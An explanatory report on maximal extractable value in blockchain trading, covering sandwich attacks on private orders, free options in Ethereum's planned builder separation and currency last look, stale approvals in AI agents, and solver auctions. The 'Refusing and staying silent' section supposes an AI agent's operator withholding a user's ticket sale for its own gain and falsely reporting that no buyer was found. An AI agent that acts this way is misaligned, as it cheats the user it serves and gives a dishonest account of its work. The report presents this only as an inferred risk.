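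Back-runners can make a sandwich attack lose money. If an arbitrage trader restores the price to 2,000 after the user's purchase but before the attacker sells, the attacker's 5.037 ETH brings in only 10,024 USDC, for a loss of about 100 USDC. The user still gets no more than the minimum, but such losses make attacks riskier.

Arbitrage can also do harm that does not appear in the price of the user's trade. *Battle of the Bots* (Lehar and Parlour, 2023) concludes only that arbitrage "may be socially beneficial or wasteful", and documents that arbitrage traders paid more than $1 million a day to those who settled their transactions privately. On public networks, competing bots bid up fees and fill blocks with failed attempts, which other users pay for. Daian and colleagues also saw a danger to the blockchain itself. In many cases, arbitrage revenue far exceeded the normal reward for producing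 a block, so a miner might gain by replacing past blocks to capture it.

*A theoretical basis for MEV* uses the term "bad" MEV for gains that are possible only by exploiting other people's pending transactions. This term does not separate trades that worsen the user's price from trades that don't, either. It covers a sandwich, since buying and reselling in an undisturbed pool earns nothing, but it also covers a back-run on a pending trade, which does not change the user's price.

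### How much hiding an order helps

A trader who can't see an order has difficulty trading ahead of and behind it. Ethereum users can make this harder by sending a transaction privately to the builders instead of putting it in the public queue.

Attackers seem to hit public trades far more often than private ones. In *Sandwiched and Silent*, Mancino and Rezzoli (2025) confirmed attacks on 123,030 public trades and 3,126 private ones in November and December 2024. Their counts of ordinary trades imply that attackers hit about one in 30 public trades but only one in 2,800 private ones. The underlying data service had labelled 19,813 private trades as victims, but even if all of those were genuine, the private rate would be only one in 440. The comparison probably makes private channels look safer than they are for an ordinary user, because they also carry many trades by professional bots, which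 are harder to exploit.

The confirmed victims of private attacks lost about $409,000 in total, with a median loss of $27, and a single bot carried out 65% of the attacks. A later study with different detection rules found substantially fewer private attacks. The study attributes part of the gap to outages in the service that records the public queue, which made some public trades look private.

Sandwich attacks may lead users to switch to private channels. About 37% of victims used a private channel within 60 days of their first public sandwich, and the share rose above 54% among those attacked seven times. Some might have switched anyway, because the private share of all Ethereum transactions grew from 32% to 50% over the four months to February 2025. Victims who switched had lost about as much as those who didn't, so the size of the loss does not explain who switched.

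The later study covers far more ground. Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues (2026), in *No Place to Hide*, searched six blockchains for sandwiches against protected orders from July 2023 to June 2026. Each of the six either hides pending orders to some extent or tries to stop later orders from overtaking earlier ones. The researchers applied three rules:

1. The same trader must buy and later resell nearly the same amount, within 1%, in one pool. Somebody else's trade in the first direction must lie in between. The two halves may be up to five blocks apart, or a comparable distance on Solana.
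2. No transaction can be both a victim and part of an attack.
3. The bot must have at least 100 sandwiches, at least 60% of them profitable before fees, and they must make up at least a quarter of its trading.

The third rule excludes trading bots that buy and sell all day and surround other people's orders by accident. It also excludes anyone who attacks only occasionally, so the totals leave out some attacks.

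| Blockchain | Protection | Sandwiches | Bots | Net profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solana | Orders go only to upcoming block producers | 28,042,725 | 8,631 | $345.2 million |
| Tron | Public queue, first come, first served | 38,567 | 12 | $643,000 |
| Ethereum | Optional private channels | 30,607 | 7 | $255,000 |
| Base | One operator with a hidden queue | 1,889 | 4 | $2,400 |
| Arbitrum | One operator with a hidden queue | 0 | 0 | – |
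| Monad | Orders go only to upcoming block producers | 0 | 0 | – |

Solana's total is so high because there were so many attacks. The average net profit there was about $12, compared with $8 on Ethereum. Very few people seem to be involved outside Solana. Heimbach and colleagues attribute all seven Ethereum bots to one operator and the 12 Tron bots to four.

Attackers also work less precisely when they can't see everything. In Ethereum's public queue, the attacker's trades are usually next to the victim's. In the private attacks, a median of 58 transactions separated the attacker's first trade from the victim's, and a median of 131 separated the victim's trade from the attacker's last. Other people's trades in the same pool can then interfere. About 92% of the private sandwiches made money before fees, compared with 99% of the public ones.

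The lack of recorded attacks on Arbitrum and Monad is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Their designs resemble those of Base and Solana, where attacks did occur. Monad had also been running for only seven months, while Solana had been running for more than three years before its first attack in the data.

Other measurements support the low figures for layer-2 networks (networks built on top of Ethereum, such as Base and Arbitrum). Gogol and colleagues searched five of them from January to September 2025 and found about 54,500 groups of three trades that looked like sandwiches. About 95% failed basic economic checks, often because the supposed attacker sold a very different amount from what it had bought. After fees, the median candidate lost between $0.44 and $2.23, depending on the network.

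Their explanation is based partly on a model, from which they estimate that an attacker who can neither see the queue nor submit trades as a package has a 5% to 20% chance of getting all three trades into one block in the right order. They searched only within single blocks, so they could not have found one of the attack series on Base, which took place entirely across blocks in February and March 2025. That series was too small to change the overall conclusion.

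### Where hidden orders leaked

Somebody has to handle a private order before it executes. Ethereum's builders see private transactions in full, which made them the obvious suspects. But attacks did not cluster in any particular builder's blocks, so Heimbach and colleagues looked at the services that pass orders to builders.

Many of those services run order-flow auctions. They show a private order to searchers (traders whose bots look for MEV), who bid for the right to back-run it. Part of the winning bid goes to the user. On Ethereum, 63% of the victims appeared in the records of at least one such auction.

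These auctions can leak in two ways. MEV-Share and MEVBlocker both hold back some details, and MEVBlocker mixes in fake orders, but a searcher who reads both can match their records to identify the real orders and combine the details each auction reveals. Another auction, Blink, shows approved searchers everything and relies on them not to misuse it. Blink appeared in the records for 62% of the victims that could be linked to an auction, but this does not prove that the attacker got the orders there, since many had also passed through other services.

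The users often had little to gain in return. Among victims whose attacker bought in the same block, the researchers ruled out any profitable back-run for 62%, usually because no other pool traded the token. For only 1.5%, they found a direct back-run that would still have been profitable after network fees. The auctions therefore exposed many orders that had little chance of earning a rebate, and Heimbach and colleagues recommend withholding such orders from searchers.

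Private orders can also leak when the network discards a block. By then the producer has already broadcast it, so anyone can read the orders inside before they go into a later block. Attackers sandwiched 2,875 private transactions after such an event, in addition to those in the table.

Competition between bots reduced the attackers' profit in these cases. For the exposed orders that later appeared in the public queue, where many bots could see them, network fees took 76% of the gross profit, and the median attack netted one cent. For orders that never appeared there, fees took 11% and the median attack netted $37. Competition moved money from the bots to those who control the order of transactions, with no sign in these figures that any of it went back to the users.

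The source of leaked orders on Solana seems to have changed. Until March 2024, the software company Jito let searchers watch orders on their way to participating validators, the operators who produce Solana's blocks. During that period, half of all sandwich attacks landed in blocks from validators with unusually high attack rates. Jito then closed the service, and over the next year and a half several organizations withdrew support from validators they suspected of helping attackers. The share of attacks in blocks from validators with unusually high attack rates fell to 2%, but there were still about 20,000 attacks a day.

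By then, the victims were concentrated among users of a few trading apps. Users of one app, Axiom, made up more than 37% of victims from the second quarter of 2025 onwards. Since an anti-front-running flag became available, Axiom had attached it to 98.5% of its users' sandwiched trades. The flag stops anyone from placing a trade ahead of the user's within the same Jito package of transactions, but not from getting ahead by another path. Heimbach and colleagues can't tell whether the apps leak orders. The apps' users may trade more of the obscure tokens that are easiest to manipulate.

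Tron does not hide orders. Its block producers process transactions in order of arrival, which Tron says stops about 98% of front-running. Bots probably get around this by seeing an order on one computer in the network and getting their own to the block producer first. The 12 bots succeeded in 74% to 96% of their attempts. On Base, one bot was active for 16 days in August 2023, at the same time as a software fault that exposed pending transactions. The other three bots on Base appear to have relied at least partly on something that no private channel can hide.

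### AI agents as targets and as builders

In early 2025, three wallets on Base made more than 230 trades in a regular pattern. About every two minutes, one of them sold a similar amount of WETH, a token that stands for ETH, to buy a different token. A bot learned the pattern, bought in a block just before the expected trade, and sold in a block just after. The orders were hidden until they executed, but the bot could read all the earlier ones on the public ledger.

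Heimbach and colleagues infer this from the timing, because they could not observe how the bot decided. Only 51% of its 239 attacks succeeded, and together they brought in $206 before fees, less than a dollar each. Two other bots also attacked wallets with regular habits, but they matched their victims' fees so closely that they may also have seen some pending orders. The victims were running scripts, and nothing shows that any was an AI agent.

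An AI agent that trades by fixed rules would have the same weakness. Ye, Xu and Wu (2026), in *When AI Agents Meet MEV*, simulated an agent that traded at regular intervals and an attacker who had seen its last 20 trades. The attacker always predicted the time and route of the next trade. When the agent added moderate randomness to its timing, size and route, the attacker was right in 54% of cases, and with strong randomness in 16%. The perfect score follows almost directly from the agent's fixed routine, and the simulation measures correct predictions, not money lost. Adding randomness may also make the agent miss the best price, because it waits or trades a different amount.

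Agents that move funds between blockchains give attackers more time. Ye and colleagues cite an earlier measurement in which trades that had to send funds from one blockchain to another took 242 seconds on average. Meanwhile, anyone can see the transfer leave the first blockchain and guess what the agent will buy on the second.

The same problem could arise in shopping. If an agent reorders printer ink on the first of every month and accepts any price up to $40, a shop that notices the pattern could charge $39 that day. This is an inference from the trading evidence, and these researchers did not measure it. The shop would need to recognise the agent and guess its cap, and competition from other shops would limit the price.

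*EVAGE* (Wen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of AI agents that reads existing research and writes, tests and repairs extraction bots without human help. The agents do this in advance because a language model is too slow to react to each order. The finished bot is an ordinary program that usually plans a trade within a fraction of a second.

The researchers tested the bots by replaying more than 1.5 million past blocks from each of the Ethereum, Base and BNB Smart Chain blockchains. The agents produced five new variants of known strategies, which earned between 1.02 and 15.97 times as much as the originals. In one case, a sale of 615 WETH had lowered the price of WETH in one of the pools it went through. The original strategy's back-run earned 9.8 WETH, whereas the agents' variant searched for the best trade size and earned 71.3 WETH. The improvement came from applying a search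 method in existing code to a new setting. The language models cost less than $60 in total.

These earnings are simulated. The tests assumed unlimited capital, and in a replay no rival bot can take the opportunity first. Some of the agents' designs also worked badly. When the agents adapted one front-running strategy to the exchange Balancer, only 1.45% of the planned attacks succeeded. In 92% of the failures, the bot had bought so much that it pushed the price past the victim's limit, and the victim's order failed.

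The cost of building an extraction bot may matter more than its earnings. Outside Solana, a handful of operators carried out nearly all the attacks on protected orders that Heimbach and colleagues measured. If a bot takes tens of dollars to build instead of months of expert work, more people can compete for the same orders. Judging by the private orders that leaked from discarded blocks, the extra competition would mostly raise the fees paid to whoever controls the ordering. A user with a 1% tolerance on a 20,000 USDC order could still lose about 200 USDC.

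## Delaying, withholding and choosing the moment

An order usually has a deadline but no set execution time, so whoever holds it can watch the market before deciding whether to fill it. Suppose a user signs an order to sell some ETH for $100,000, its current market value, within the next five minutes, and only one executor can fill it. The executor waits until the last moment. If the ETH is then worth $100,300, the executor buys it for $100,000 and resells it for a $300 profit. If it is worth $99,700, the executor lets the order expire and loses nothing.

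The user's signature gives the executor a free option, which is the ability to wait and see how prices move before deciding whether to act. Traders on financial markets pay for contracts that give them this choice.

### What the option is worth

Assume that the price change over the window follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of s dollars. The executor collects the change when it is positive and nothing when it is negative, which is worth s/√(2π) on average, or roughly 0.4s. Because s grows with the square root of time,

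option value ≈ 0.4 × D × σ × √T

where D is the size of the order, σ is the annual volatility (the standard deviation of a year's price change, as a fraction of the price) and T is the length of the window in years. At 70% volatility, s is $216 for a five-minute window, and the option is worth about $86. For a day, s is $3,664 and the option is worth about $1,460. A day is 288 times as long as five minutes, but the option is only 17 times as valuable.

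A user can make the option less valuable by asking for a better price. The last column below assumes that the user demands at least $100,500 for the same ETH.

| Window | Option value at the market price | Option value at 0.5% above it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five minutes | $86 | $0.75 |
| One hour | $298 | $113 |
| One day | $1,460 | $1,225 |

The price rarely rises enough in five minutes to make the second order worth filling. It often does in a day, so over that period the higher price removes only about a sixth of the option's value.

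The calculation assumes that the price has no trend, that the executor can trade elsewhere without fees, and that no rival can fill the order first. Fees reduce the value, and so does competition, because an executor that waits may lose the order to a rival. A sudden rise in volatility increases it, and the user can't adjust a price already in a signed message.

An honest executor would have bought the user's ETH at once for $100,000. An executor that waits pays the same $100,000 if the price rises, but if the price falls, it doesn't buy, and the user is left with ETH that is worth less. On average, this leaves the user of the five-minute order $86 worse off, which is what the executor gains. Executors have much less reason to wait with fixed-price payments, such as those on Base.

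### Builders that can cancel their own blocks

The best-studied free option of this kind is in a planned change to Ethereum. Under MEV-Boost, proposers and builders depend on relays, intermediaries that hold a builder's block and publish it once the proposer has signed a summary of it. D'Amato, Flaig and colleagues (2024), in *EIP-7732*, specify a way to do without them, known as enshrined proposer-builder separation (ePBS):

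1. Builders send signed bids. Each bid contains the hash of a block and the amount the builder will pay for its inclusion.
2. The proposer publishes one bid at the start of the slot. The payment comes out of a deposit the builder has made.
3. The builder reveals the block's transactions later in the slot, and a committee of 512 validators votes on whether everything arrived on time.
4. If it didn't, the slot stays empty and none of the transactions take effect.

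The builder owes the bid even if it reveals nothing, as long as enough validators saw the proposer's part in time. This protects the proposer. It also means the builder has already spent the money when it decides whether to reveal, so withholding costs nothing extra.

*The Free Option Problem of ePBS* (Mazorra, Öz and colleagues, 2025) analyses what a builder could do with this choice. A builder, or a trading firm that works with it, often includes its own trades in a block. It might buy ETH from an exchange pool and plan to sell it on a conventional exchange such as Binance. If the price on Binance falls before the reveal, the builder can cancel the purchase by withholding the block.

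In the design studied, a block's transactions were due four seconds into the slot. Its blobs, the large packages of data that layer-2 networks attach to Ethereum blocks, were due by ten seconds. A missing blob voids the whole block. Because blobs take about two seconds to spread through the network, the builder could hold one back and wait until about eight seconds after committing to decide whether to release it.

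Let y be the value of the ETH the builder buys and r the percentage change in its outside price over the window τ. The block's profit at the end of the window is

Π_τ(y) = Π_0(y) + r × y

where Π_0(y) is the profit at the moment of commitment. It includes μ, the value of everything else in the block, such as fees from other people's transactions. The builder then solves

V* = max over y of E[max(0, Π_τ(y))]

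and withholds the block with probability P* = Pr[Π_τ(y*) < 0], where y* is the best position. The zero inside the formula is the option, since the builder never has to accept a loss. The executor in the earlier example could not change the size of the $100,000 order, but the builder chooses y.

Suppose a pool holds ETH worth $100 million, its price equals the outside price, and the block has no other value. At 70% annual volatility, the standard deviation of the price over eight seconds is 0.035%. Under the formula of Mazorra and colleagues, the best position is 0.61 times this standard deviation times the value of the pool's ETH, or about $21,500. Buying that much raises the pool's price to 0.043% above the outside price, so the trade starts at a loss and is profitable only if ETH rises by more than about 0.02%. The builder would withhold 73% of these blocks and gain little more than a dollar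 on average. But the gain grows with the square of volatility, because a more volatile price also justifies a larger position. Ten times the volatility would raise the average gain to about $125.

Real blocks are usually worth revealing for their other contents. The researchers prove several results about when they aren't:

- The option's value rises with volatility and with the length of the window.
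- If price changes are normal and the pool keeps the product of its holdings constant, the probability of withholding also rises with volatility.
- Both the value and the probability rise with the amount of money in the exchange pools.
- A higher μ makes withholding less likely, since the builder has more to lose.

Measures that protect users from sandwich attacks reduce μ, so by the last result they make withholding more attractive. The pools' depositors bear the direct trading loss, because the builder cancels exactly the trades on which they would have gained. Everyone else whose transaction was in the block has to wait for a later block.

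### How often withholding would have paid

Mazorra and colleagues examined about 1.9 million Ethereum blocks from January 2024 to March 2025 that contained trades by 23 large firms active on both centralized and decentralized exchanges. They valued each trade at Binance prices eight seconds after the start of the slot. One block, built by the market leader Titan, was 0.058 ETH in profit at the start of its slot. The price of ETH then fell, erasing the profit after about 3.5 seconds and leaving a loss of 0.064 ETH after eight. Titan could have avoided that loss by withholding the block.

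Withholding would have been profitable in 0.82% of blocks. That share was much higher when prices moved sharply, and reached 6.1% on 4 March 2025. The money was even more concentrated. The options were worth 0.84 ETH in total on a typical day, but more than 40 ETH on four volatile days. On one of those four days, seven blocks accounted for over half of the total.

Withholding would have been profitable in less than 0.8% of blocks for the two largest builders, which had plenty of other transactions to include. It would have been profitable in 23% of blocks for one tiny builder that drew 85% of its block value from trades between the two kinds of exchange.

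The data come from a time when these builders could not withhold blocks. With that option, they would have made larger trades, so the true rate could be higher. On the other hand, a few of the largest losses probably came from the firms' own trades moving the price on Binance. An empty slot also makes the next one more valuable, because the waiting transactions are still there to collect. Allowing for this, withholding would be profitable in only 0.3% of the blocks that follow an empty slot.

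Three of the four researchers work at Flashbots, which developed MEV-Boost. They could be more critical of the change because it would partly replace MEV-Boost. But Flashbots' *An MEV Perspective on Glamsterdam* supports the change's aims and predicts that bypassing relays will be good for the market overall, though it calls the free option a major risk.

### A shorter window or a penalty

The same researchers tested two remedies on the historical blocks: less time to decide, and a fine for withholding.

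| Remedy | Fall in blocks worth withholding, all days | Blocks worth withholding, 4 March 2025 | Total option value that day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (eight seconds, no fine) | – | 6.1% | 40.0 ETH |
| Six-second window | over 33% | 4.5% | 26.4 ETH |
| Four-second window | over 50% | 3.0% | 15.6 ETH |
| Two-second window | over 77% | 1.6% | 5.6 ETH |
| Fine of 0.075 ETH | about 75% | 1.8% | 25.9 ETH |
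| Fine of 0.15 ETH | 83% | 1.1% | 20.0 ETH |
| Fine of 0.5 ETH | 87% | 0.3% | 8.8 ETH |

A fine deters withholding except in the few cases where it would earn a lot. On 4 March, almost the same share of blocks was worth withholding under a fine of 0.075 ETH as under a two-second window, but the options to withhold were worth more than four times as much under the fine.

Each remedy has drawbacks. A shorter window gives the network less time to process transactions and spread blobs, and one reason for the redesign was to allow more time for this. Fines require builders to keep more money in reserve, which discourages small builders, and they also penalize builders that miss the deadline by accident.

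In a simulation, a self-adjusting fine limited withholding about as well as a fixed fine, but with a lower average fine. Each withheld block raised the fine by about 0.012 ETH, and each ordinary block lowered it by about a thousandth of that. The fine averaged 0.104 ETH, and 0.096% of blocks were withheld. A fixed fine had to be 0.5 ETH to achieve about the same rate.

The change is not yet live. It is part of an upgrade called Glamsterdam, which reached the Sepolia test network on 6 October 2026, according to the Ethereum Foundation's *Protocol Announcements* (2026). Its launch on a second test network, Hoodi, slipped from 26 October to 15 December. In late November, EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026) reported that the upgrade still had no date for Ethereum's main network.

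The current specification has no fine for withholding. D'Amato and colleagues acknowledge the free option and mention variable penalties only as a proposal by others. Transactions are now due six seconds into the slot, and at nine seconds the committee votes, including on whether the blob data is available. If blobs still take two seconds to spread, a builder has about seven seconds to decide, so the window has barely shrunk. In *EIP-7732 Amendment*, McMenamin suggests a different fix, having the proposer commit to a block only in the last seconds before the committee's deadline.

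Proposers will also be able to delay their choice of bid and show early bids to other builders to provoke higher ones. *From PBS to ePBS* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows in a model that this can backfire. Builders expect the proposer to use their early bids against them, so those with low-value blocks start by bidding nothing, while those with high-value blocks may pay extra to settle at once. If every builder starts at zero, the proposer waits, risks missing the slot, and can earn less than in a simple auction without delay. The proposer would be better off if it could credibly promise not to wait.

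### Last look in currency trading

Currency dealers already use a similar right, called last look. Suppose a dealer offers to sell euros at $1.1002 and a customer agrees to buy €1 million. The dealer can still refuse for a short time, usually milliseconds. If the market price rises to $1.1006 in that time, the dealer would lose $400 by going ahead, so it rejects the trade and the customer has to try again at the higher price. If the price falls, the dealer accepts.

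By the formula above, with annual volatility of 10%, the option to hold a $1 million trade for a tenth of a second is worth only about $2.25. A dealer that handles thousands of such trades a day could still make a good deal of money, and more if it took longer to answer.

Dealers reasonably defend last look by arguing that a firm quote is itself a free option for the customer. A dealer may show prices on more than 20 trading platforms and can't update them all at once. Fast traders, known as latency arbitrageurs, look for prices that are a moment out of date and trade on them before the dealer can react.

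Cartea, Jaimungal and Walton (2018), in *Foreign Exchange Markets with Last Look*, model a market with these fast traders and slower customers, who sometimes trade on an old price only because they haven't seen the new one. The dealer can't tell the two groups apart. Competition forces it to break even, so it sets its spread, the difference between its buying and selling prices, just wide enough to cover its losses to fast traders. Last look limits those losses and leads to tighter spreads in a market with a single trading platform.

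Slower customers benefit from the tighter spread on every trade that goes through, but the dealer rejects the trades on which they would have gained most. Whether they are better off overall depends on how often the dealer rejects their trades and how much they need a guaranteed trade. If customers can choose between a platform with last look and one without, either both platforms or only one can survive in the model. When both survive, the one with last look sometimes has the wider spreads.

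These theoretical results assume that the dealer uses last look only to reject trades whose losses exceed a fixed threshold. Some market participants told British authorities in 2015 that last look also tempts dealers to delay their answer while they watch the market, or to trade ahead of the customer. The FX Global Code, a voluntary set of standards for currency trading, addresses both concerns. Under the code, dealers should use last look to check whether a trade is valid and its price still current, and should disclose how they use it. While deciding, they should not trade on what a customer's request reveals.

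### Approvals that go stale

Delay can also do harm when nobody is trying to profit from it. An AI agent may check a price, spend several seconds working out what to do, and then act on a page that has since changed. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. A July 2026 survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, found only two papers on it, so the evidence is still limited.

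*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) took 66 office, banking and travel tasks from an existing benchmark and found that 56 involved reading something and later acting as if it hadn't changed. Its agent, based on the now outdated GPT-4o, averaged 1.77 seconds between reading and acting. Merging the two steps into a single tool call cut this to 0.08 seconds.

Preventing risky plans proved harder. Rewriting the user's request to discourage them reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 out of 66 to 53. With all the defences together, the share of completed runs that contained the flaw fell from 12% to 8%. The 12% looks low given how many plans were vulnerable, possibly because the researchers' automatic detector recognized only 14% of the vulnerable sequences the agent produced.

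In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-source agents that operate a web browser. In one test, the user asks the agent to buy a ticket if it costs no more than $600. The page shows $500 when the agent looks, then changes to $700 while the agent is planning its click. Other tests moved buttons, reduced the stock to zero or let a login code expire. Every agent failed at least one of the three types of test (layout changes, data changes and expiring steps). Agents that identify a button by its place in the page's code, instead of its position on the screen, often coped with a changed layout. They were no better protected against a changed price, because the button was still the right one.

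A seller that controls the page can choose when to change it. A signed price cap of $600 would stop the $700 purchase if something outside the agent checked the cap at payment. The seller could still raise the price from $500 to $599 during the same few seconds.

One defence is to set a time limit on each approval based on how quickly things are changing. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, calculate this freshness window as

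window = distance to the limit / recent change per step

with a maximum, so that a quiet period can't make an approval last indefinitely. Suppose a computer network may lose at most 10% of its data packets, is losing 4%, and has recently been changing by about one percentage point per step. An approval is then good for six steps. If it takes eight steps to arrive, the system discards it and does something safe instead.

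The researchers tested this in five simulated systems, including a sensor network and an online marketplace. With a delay of eight steps, 3.4% to 24.7% of approvals that had been correct were wrong by the time the system used them. The freshness window reduced this to 0% to 1.8%. The approvals came from a fixed rule, not a language model, and nobody was trying to manipulate the systems. A sudden jump can also exceed the estimate, which is based on recent changes.

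The other defence is to check again just before acting. Jiang and colleagues built a monitor that records changes to a web page while the agent plans its next action. If anything relevant has changed, the monitor cancels the action and alerts the user. This cuts the time in which the page can change unnoticed from several seconds to roughly a tenth of a second.

To close the gap completely, the check has to take place where the information is kept. D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with factory control software in *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*. Whenever they checked a copy of the machine's state, an operator could pause the line just after the check and the old command would still go through. The gap disappeared only when the controller itself made the check as it carried out the command. In the strictest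 design, each command includes the version number of the state it relies on, and the controller rejects the command if that number has changed, even if the change came from a pause that has since been undone.

But if the version number covers too much, unrelated changes cancel valid commands. In the worst case, every valid command failed. Traders who set their slippage tolerance to zero have the same problem. A limit price on a blockchain is the right kind of check, because the exchange contract tests it in the same step as the trade. But the contract tests only whether the price is within the user's limit, and a sandwich attack keeps the price within that limit.

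### Refusing and staying silent

A signature permits an action but doesn't require it. Builders and dealers profit by acting only when the price suits them, and an AI agent's operator could do the same. Suppose a user authorizes an agent to sell a concert ticket for $300 within a week. The operator could wait, buy the ticket through an associate if its value has risen, and otherwise report that the agent found no buyer. If ticket prices had an annual volatility of 100%, this option would be worth about $17.

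The ticket sale example is an inference from financial markets. The studies of AI agents described here measured mistakes caused by delay, not whether agents or their operators withhold actions for gain. But withholding would be harder to notice in the ticket sale than in either market. Anyone can see an empty Ethereum slot, and a currency dealer's customer learns of a rejection almost at once. The ticket's owner hears only that there was no buyer, which an honest agent would sometimes have to report too.

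Checks just before execution could also give the executor an excuse to cancel, since an agent that may cancel whenever something has changed has a form of last look. Such a check protects the user if it tests the user's own conditions and somebody other than the executor runs it. If the executor decides which changes count, it can cancel the sales it would rather not make. The counterparty may also be able to block a deal. A shop that no longer wants to sell at a low price could keep changing its page so that the agent's monitor cancels every attempt to buy. A login code that always expires before the agent can enter it would have a similar effect, and Jiang and colleagues warn that an agent that only retries may never finish.

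The shorter window is the easier of the two builder remedies to apply to the ticket sale. The owner could authorize the sale for an hour at a time and set a new price each hour, although this takes more of the owner's attention. A fine would be harder to administer. Ethereum has a committee that can vote on whether a block arrived in time, but to fine the ticket agent fairly, somebody would have to show that a buyer was available at $300 and that the agent could have found them.

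## How solvers choose the route for a signed order

A user who signs an intent sets the worst result they will accept, but the solver decides where to search for a price and how thoroughly. An order can therefore go through promptly, with no other trades around it, and still return less than it should. Whether the user gets more than the minimum depends mostly on how many other solvers compete for the order and how good they are.

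### From quote to settlement

Suppose a user wants to sell 10 ETH for USDC through a service that uses solvers.

1. The user's app asks for a quote. Solvers estimate what they could deliver, and the service returns the best estimate, 20,000 USDC.
2. The app subtracts a slippage tolerance of 1%, and the user signs an order. It contains the token and amount to sell, the token to buy, a minimum of 19,800 USDC and an expiry time.
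3. Solvers compete for the order. Some search for the best path through public exchange pools. Others are professional market makers that sell from their own stock and then offset the trade on a conventional exchange.
4. The winner submits a transaction. A settlement contract checks the signature and makes sure that the user receives at least 19,800 USDC.

Suppose the winning solver can sell the ETH for 20,050 USDC, which is 250 USDC above the minimum. The settlement contract would accept the trade even if the solver kept the full 250 USDC, so only the service's rules and competition from other solvers can make the solver share any of it. On CoW Protocol, the trader, the solver and the protocol split this surplus, according to DL News' *A crypto user accidentally swapped $50m for $37,000*.

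No contract can check whether 20,050 USDC was the best price available. Chitra, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) point out in *An Analysis of Intent-Based Markets* that the computers that validate a blockchain can't verify that a user received the most any outside venue would have paid. They can verify only conditions that appear in the result, such as a minimum amount.

### Two kinds of auction

CoW Protocol uses a batch auction. Solvers submit proposals for each batch without seeing one another's, and the service selects those that are best for users. Everyone who trades the same pair of tokens in a batch gets the same price. A batch can also match a buyer directly with a seller, without using the pools, but an earlier study of CoW found that such matches were too rare to help much.

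UniswapX and 1inch Fusion use a declining-price (Dutch) auction. The signed order contains a price that starts out favourable to the user and falls over time to the minimum. The first solver to accept fills the order. For the 10 ETH, the price might start at 20,100 USDC and fall towards 19,800. A lone solver would wait until the end and make 250 USDC. If a rival can obtain 20,030 USDC, the solver has to accept before the price falls that far, and it keeps only about 20 USDC.

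The second version of UniswapX adds a round of quotes. The service collects non-binding quotes before the user signs and firm ones afterwards, and the solver with the best firm quote wins the right to fill the order. Chitra and colleagues describe a penalty for a winner that fails to fill the order, which then goes to an ordinary exchange pool.

The two designs are less different than they look. A solver watching a price fall has to decide how much profit to risk losing by waiting, and a solver writing a sealed bid has the same decision to make. Chitra and colleagues therefore analyse the declining-price auction as a sealed-bid one. If k solvers compete and one of them can obtain a price p, it offers the user

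bid = p − (∫ F(x)^(k−1) dx) / F(p)^(k−1)

where F(x) is the probability that any one rival can obtain no more than x, and the integral runs from the price on the public market to p. The second term is the profit the solver tries to keep.

To see what this means for the user, suppose each solver's best price is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100 above the minimum, which is also what the public market would pay. A solver that can obtain $80 above it will offer $40 against one rival, but $72 against nine. On average:

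| Solvers | Best price any solver can obtain | What the user receives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $50 | $0 |
| 2 | $67 | $33 |
| 5 | $83 | $67 |
| 10 | $91 | $82 |
| 100 | $99 | $98 |

The user receives, on average, what the second-best solver could have obtained. With ten solvers, that is $82 above the minimum, and adding another 90 solvers raises it by only $16.

### Why few solvers compete

In the same example, a solver's average profit per order is $16.67 with one rival, $3.33 with four and $0.91 with nine. Solvers also have to pay for software, servers and staff before they win anything. In Chitra and colleagues' model, each potential solver has its own entry cost and enters only if it expects to earn that cost back.

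The number of solvers that enter then grows much more slowly than the number that could. When there is a ceiling on how good a price can be, as in the example, it grows with the cube root of the number of potential solvers. Doubling the entrants therefore takes eight times as many potential solvers, and as few as five out of 100 enter. When exceptionally good prices are possible but rare, the number of entrants grows with the square root, and as few as 10 out of 100 enter.

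In a more extreme case, where a few prices are so good that they dominate the average, every potential solver enters in the hope of finding one. But the user gains little, because the winner only has to beat the runner-up's price, which is usually far worse than the price the winner found.

Solvers can also get in one another's way. If ten of them hunt for the same scarce token, they drive up the cost of obtaining it. In the second part of the model, each solver chooses how much effort e to put into the search, at a cost of α(k) × e² / 2. The function α(k) describes how much harder the search gets as the number of solvers rises. When all solvers respond to one another, their effort satisfies

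α(k) × e × (1 + ke)² = 1

The next table applies this formula to two cases, again on a scale where the best possible improvement is $100.

| Solvers | User's average gain if rivals don't affect search costs (α = 1) | User's average gain if costs rise with the square of the number of solvers (α = k²) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | $10.60 | $3.00 |
| 5 | $24.90 | $1.40 |
| 10 | $35.30 | $0.60 |

In the first case, the user wants as many solvers as possible. In the second, each solver searches so much less when others enter that the user does better with only two solvers. Which case applies depends on whether the cost rises faster than the number of solvers. Chitra and colleagues conclude that intents can improve on exchange pools for widely traded tokens but probably can't for very illiquid ones, and that a service may sometimes be right to limit entry.

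UniswapX had few active solvers. More than 2,000 addresses had filled orders there since 2023, but only 12 did so in January 2024, and the top three handled about 79% of daily volume. This fits the model but doesn't really test it, because Uniswap Labs decided who could be a solver.

### What users received

Yuminaga, Chen and Sui (2025), in *Execution Welfare Across Solver-based DEXes*, compared real orders with simulated ones. They collected trades on CoW, 1inch Fusion and UniswapX from August 2023 to February 2024 in two pairs: USDC against WETH, and PEPE, a joke token, against WETH. For each order, they calculated what the user would have received from the largest pool for that pair on each of two versions of the exchange Uniswap, after fees. Version 2 spreads its depositors' money over all possible prices, while version 3 lets them concentrate it around the current one. The measure is

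execution welfare = (solver's output − pool's output) / pool's output

For USDC and WETH, solvers on all three services clearly beat the version 2 pool. Against the version 3 pool, the typical gain was close to zero or slightly negative, and only CoW consistently did better. For PEPE, solvers easily beat version 3, which held little PEPE, but hardly improved on version 2, which held most of it. The typical order therefore gained little over the better pool for its pair.

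Large orders gained more. The figures below compare USDC and WETH trades with version 3.

| Service | Largest orders | Small orders | Concentration of solvers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoW | Over 0.2% better, some nearly 1.5% | Very uneven | Largest has 25%, next five about 10% each |
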